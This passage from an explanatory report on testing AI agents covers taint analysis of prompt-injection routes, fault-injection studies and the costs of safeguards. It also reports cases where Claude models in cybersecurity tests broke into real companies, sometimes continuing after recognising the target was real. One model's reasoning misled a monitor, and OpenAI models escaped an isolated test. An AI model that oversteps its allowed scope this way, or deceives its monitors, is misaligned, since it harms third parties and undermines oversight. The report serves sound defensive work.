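The three percentages measure different things on different tasks, so they can't be ranked. In each case, a test that checked only whether the agent finished its job would have missed most of the failures. *SEAM* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agent can recognize each hazard, such as an allergy, only by combining two facts that are harmless on their own, and every task has a harmless version for comparison.

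### Following text to whatever executes it

A reviewer looking for unexpected code execution can start by listing every place where outsiders' text enters the system, such as tickets, web pages, bug reports, package documentation and stored memory. A second list covers everything that can execute text, including shells, interpreters, database engines, editors that start programs named in settings files, and functions that rebuild stored objects. The reviewer then looks for ways that text from the sources on the first list could reach anything on the second. Security engineers call this taint analysis because they mark outside text as tainted, and everything computed from it inherits the mark.

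In ordinary software, a programmer can remove the taint mark by checking the input, for instance by accepting a city name only if it is in a list of cities. The analysis is much less precise for a language model. Any word the model writes may depend on any word in its context, so once it has read one untrusted document, the reviewer has to treat all its later output as tainted. For a coding agent that reads strangers' projects, this rule marks nearly every command, so it no longer separates dangerous commands from harmless ones.

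The method therefore works best on the software around the model. It would have exposed the hotel-search flaw in Semantic Kernel, where the framework ran a search term as code, and reviewers would not have needed to predict what the model would write. The same review should cover functions that a programmer accidentally made available to the model and, as in Pillar Security's findings, programs outside the sandbox that run files the agent has written. Each new tool or editor extension can add a route, so the company has to repeat the review when its setup changes.

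The tester needs an experiment for routes that depend on the model's judgement. The AI Now Institute's test with the geopy library is a suitable pattern. The tester plants a program that only records that it ran, gives the agent a normal task, then checks for the record, and repeats the test many times.

### Introducing faults on purpose

It is hard to test for cascading failures by waiting for them to happen, so engineers deliberately introduce a fault and follow its effects. This practice, called fault injection, is much older than AI agents. Netflix popularized a version of it by causing failures in its own live systems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) recounts this example and applies the idea to agents.

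A company could test its support desk by planting a false fraud mark on one invented customer. After the agents have worked through a day's tickets, the tester compares every database, message log and memory store with those from a run of the same tickets without the mark. The differences show which agents and systems the fault reached. The share of recipients that accepted the mark is an estimate of *q*, the acceptance probability in the simple model of spread.

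Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built software that sits between an agent and its tools and interferes with some of the results. It can change a word or a number, return an error, delay the answer or withhold it. To choose a realistic mixture of these faults, they used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions from public projects that provide MCP tools. They ran two open models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three agent frameworks.

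With faults, the average score for completing a task fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet the agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the model and framework, so monitoring only whether they finished would have revealed little of this decline. The larger model was no more tolerant of faults than the smaller one. The experiment was a stress test, since 91% of the faults in the mixture were permanent. Another language model assigned the scores. The experiment tested single agents, so it measures how an agent handles a bad result but not how far the error spreads to other agents.

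Zhou and colleagues tracked faults between agents with software that intercepts a message after one agent sends it and before the next reads it, confirms that the fault arrived, and records what happens afterwards. Runs without a fault pass through the same software, so interception cannot explain differences between runs with and without faults. The effect depended heavily on where the fault occurred. When the final handover of evidence was lost in web administration tasks, agents in the Flat structure still succeeded at least 94% of the time, while the two structures without a second route for the evidence never succeeded. Those two structures succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs when an earlier message was lost, so testing only that message would have made them seem fairly robust.

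Developers can also inject faults at the connection to the language model, for example by simulating a rate limit. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) does this and labels the affected step in the log, so developers can tell injected faults from real ones.

### When a test reaches real systems

More realistic tests find more failures, but a test with live connections can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, described a fourth case.

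The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. A misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, gave the models internet access, although their instructions described a simulation without it. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack.

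| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name, and obtained credentials and data | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 real systems ran | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
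| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

In July Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic maintains that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Both explanations can be true, because the harm required both the open connection and the models' behaviour.

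Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic found the first three by searching 141,006 runs. Six of those runs were involved, or about one in 23,500, so someone reading a sample of a few hundred would almost certainly have missed them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had contacted by July had not detected the break-ins. A monitor that reads models' reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. A record of network traffic is better evidence of which systems a test has reached, because it does not depend on the model's reasoning.

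Anthropic says it could have helped to test every path to the internet beforehand, watch the logs during the runs, and tell the model which systems were in scope. Isolation can fail even when it is configured correctly. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated test and had then entered systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it also took unauthorised actions.

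A company testing an ordinary support agent faces a smaller version of this risk. Its test copy should contain invented customers, credentials that work nowhere else and an email service that delivers nothing. This makes the test less realistic, so failures that depend on how a real outside service behaves may appear only later.

### Safeguards and what they cost

There is much less evidence about safeguards than about failures. In 390 of AIR's 487 records, the sources do not report how any controls performed, so Kumar and colleagues exclude control outcomes from their analysis. The other 97 records would be a poor sample because a safeguard that works usually leaves no incident to report. The best measurements come from controlled tests, which cover only some of the common safeguards.

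#### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A narrow credential limits which actions an agent can take and on which data. A token that could only manage web domains could not have deleted PocketOS's database. A short expiry time limits how long a stolen or forgotten credential works. If Cline's exposed npm token had lasted only an hour, it would have expired long before somebody used it.

The main drawback of narrow credentials is the administrative work. Somebody has to decide what each task requires, then issue and renew more credentials. An agent may stop halfway through a long job when a credential expires, and staff who tire of these interruptions may go back to broad tokens. Narrow credentials also do not prevent mistakes within their scope. An agent that needs to make refunds, for example, can still refund the wrong customer.

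#### Confirmation before irreversible actions

Telling agents to ask for confirmation before acting has the clearest measured effect. In a trial with 115 SABENCH tasks and three models, this reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but completed tasks fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Some of this loss may come from the benchmark, which does not simulate a full conversation with the user. Requiring the agent to write a structured preview of each change led to a smaller drop in completed tasks, but clearly reduced unauthorised changes for only one of the three models. Both measures were instructions to the model, which would be easier to bypass than software that blocks actions until a person approves them.

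A common objection to permission prompts is that people approve them by habit. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approve 93% of them. This could reflect habit, but most requests may also deserve approval. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, users who approve 93% reject 70, and those 70 could include all 10 harmful requests or none of them. To measure the effect of habit, researchers would have to insert harmful requests and count how many of them users approve.

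The objection is still a good reason to ask for approval less often and to give more information each time. In the case of the 614 links, a prompt that gave the number of files, 55,550, would have been harder to approve by habit than one that gave only the name of a cleanup script. Software rather than the agent has to count the files, because an agent that misunderstands the links would describe the deletion incorrectly.

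A delay before deletion, such as the 48 hours that Railway added to its API, can replace some confirmations. The company pays for extra storage, and data that a customer wants erased remain for two more days. A delay does not help once a payment or an email has gone out.

#### Isolation of running code

Isolation can remove a route to harm, as the temporary database did in the rebuilt version of the Replit deletion. That result comes from only 15 sessions, so it is consistent with a true rate of harm as high as 18%, but even that would be much lower than the rate of about half without isolation.

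A strict sandbox also blocks useful work. An agent without internet access cannot install a missing package or read current documentation, and developers who need the agent to do these things will make exceptions. The company still has to control what happens to files that leave the sandbox.

#### Limits on rate and spending

A limit reduces the damage a mistake can do, though it doesn't prevent the mistake. If an agent can refund at most 20 customers an hour, up to $50 each, it can lose no more than $1,000 an hour, even when its reasoning is wrong. A cap on output would similarly have limited the costs run up by the malicious tool server in *Beyond Max Tokens*. *AgentDoG* (2026) lists such wasteful execution as a separate type of failure, even when the agent completes the task.

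A limit has to count the actions that cause the damage. A limit on tool calls per minute would not have stopped the agent that followed the 614 links, because it used a single script. A limit on deleted files, enforced by the file system or the sandbox, could have paused the script after the first hundred. It would also pause every legitimate cleanup of more than a hundred files until a person approved it.

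#### Circuit breakers between agents

A circuit breaker is software that stops passing requests to a component after a set number of failures, which can end retry loops. After a pause, it lets one request through and resumes normal traffic if that request succeeds.

A conventional circuit breaker reacts to errors and timeouts, not to wrong answers. Iannillo and colleagues derived a mixture of faults from public reports, in which 71% were explicit errors, 10% were delays or missing responses, and 19% were wrong or malformed results that arrived on time. A conventional breaker would let that last group through. Like incomplete messages between agents, these results often give no immediate sign that anything is wrong.

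A breaker between agents therefore needs to check content too. It could reject a fraud mark that does not refer to a payment record, or hold all new marks if their number suddenly triples. Zhou and colleagues also tested mechanisms that recover missing evidence and mechanisms that protect workflow execution, and found that each kind rescued runs the other did not. The main drawback is false alarms, because a breaker that opens unnecessarily stops correct work, and in a fraud-detection team it might also delay a real warning.

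#### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup helps only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it, so it is risky to keep backups in the same volume as the database, as Railway did for PocketOS. It is safer to keep them in a separate account where the agent's computer can add backups but not delete them.

Backups take up storage, and a company that backs up once a night can still lose up to a day's work. Customers may also have no service while the company restores the data. The company has to practise restoring its backups, or it may discover during an outage that a copy is incomplete. Even a perfect backup only recovers data that the agent destroyed or altered, and can't undo a disclosure such as emailing Ben's address to Ana.
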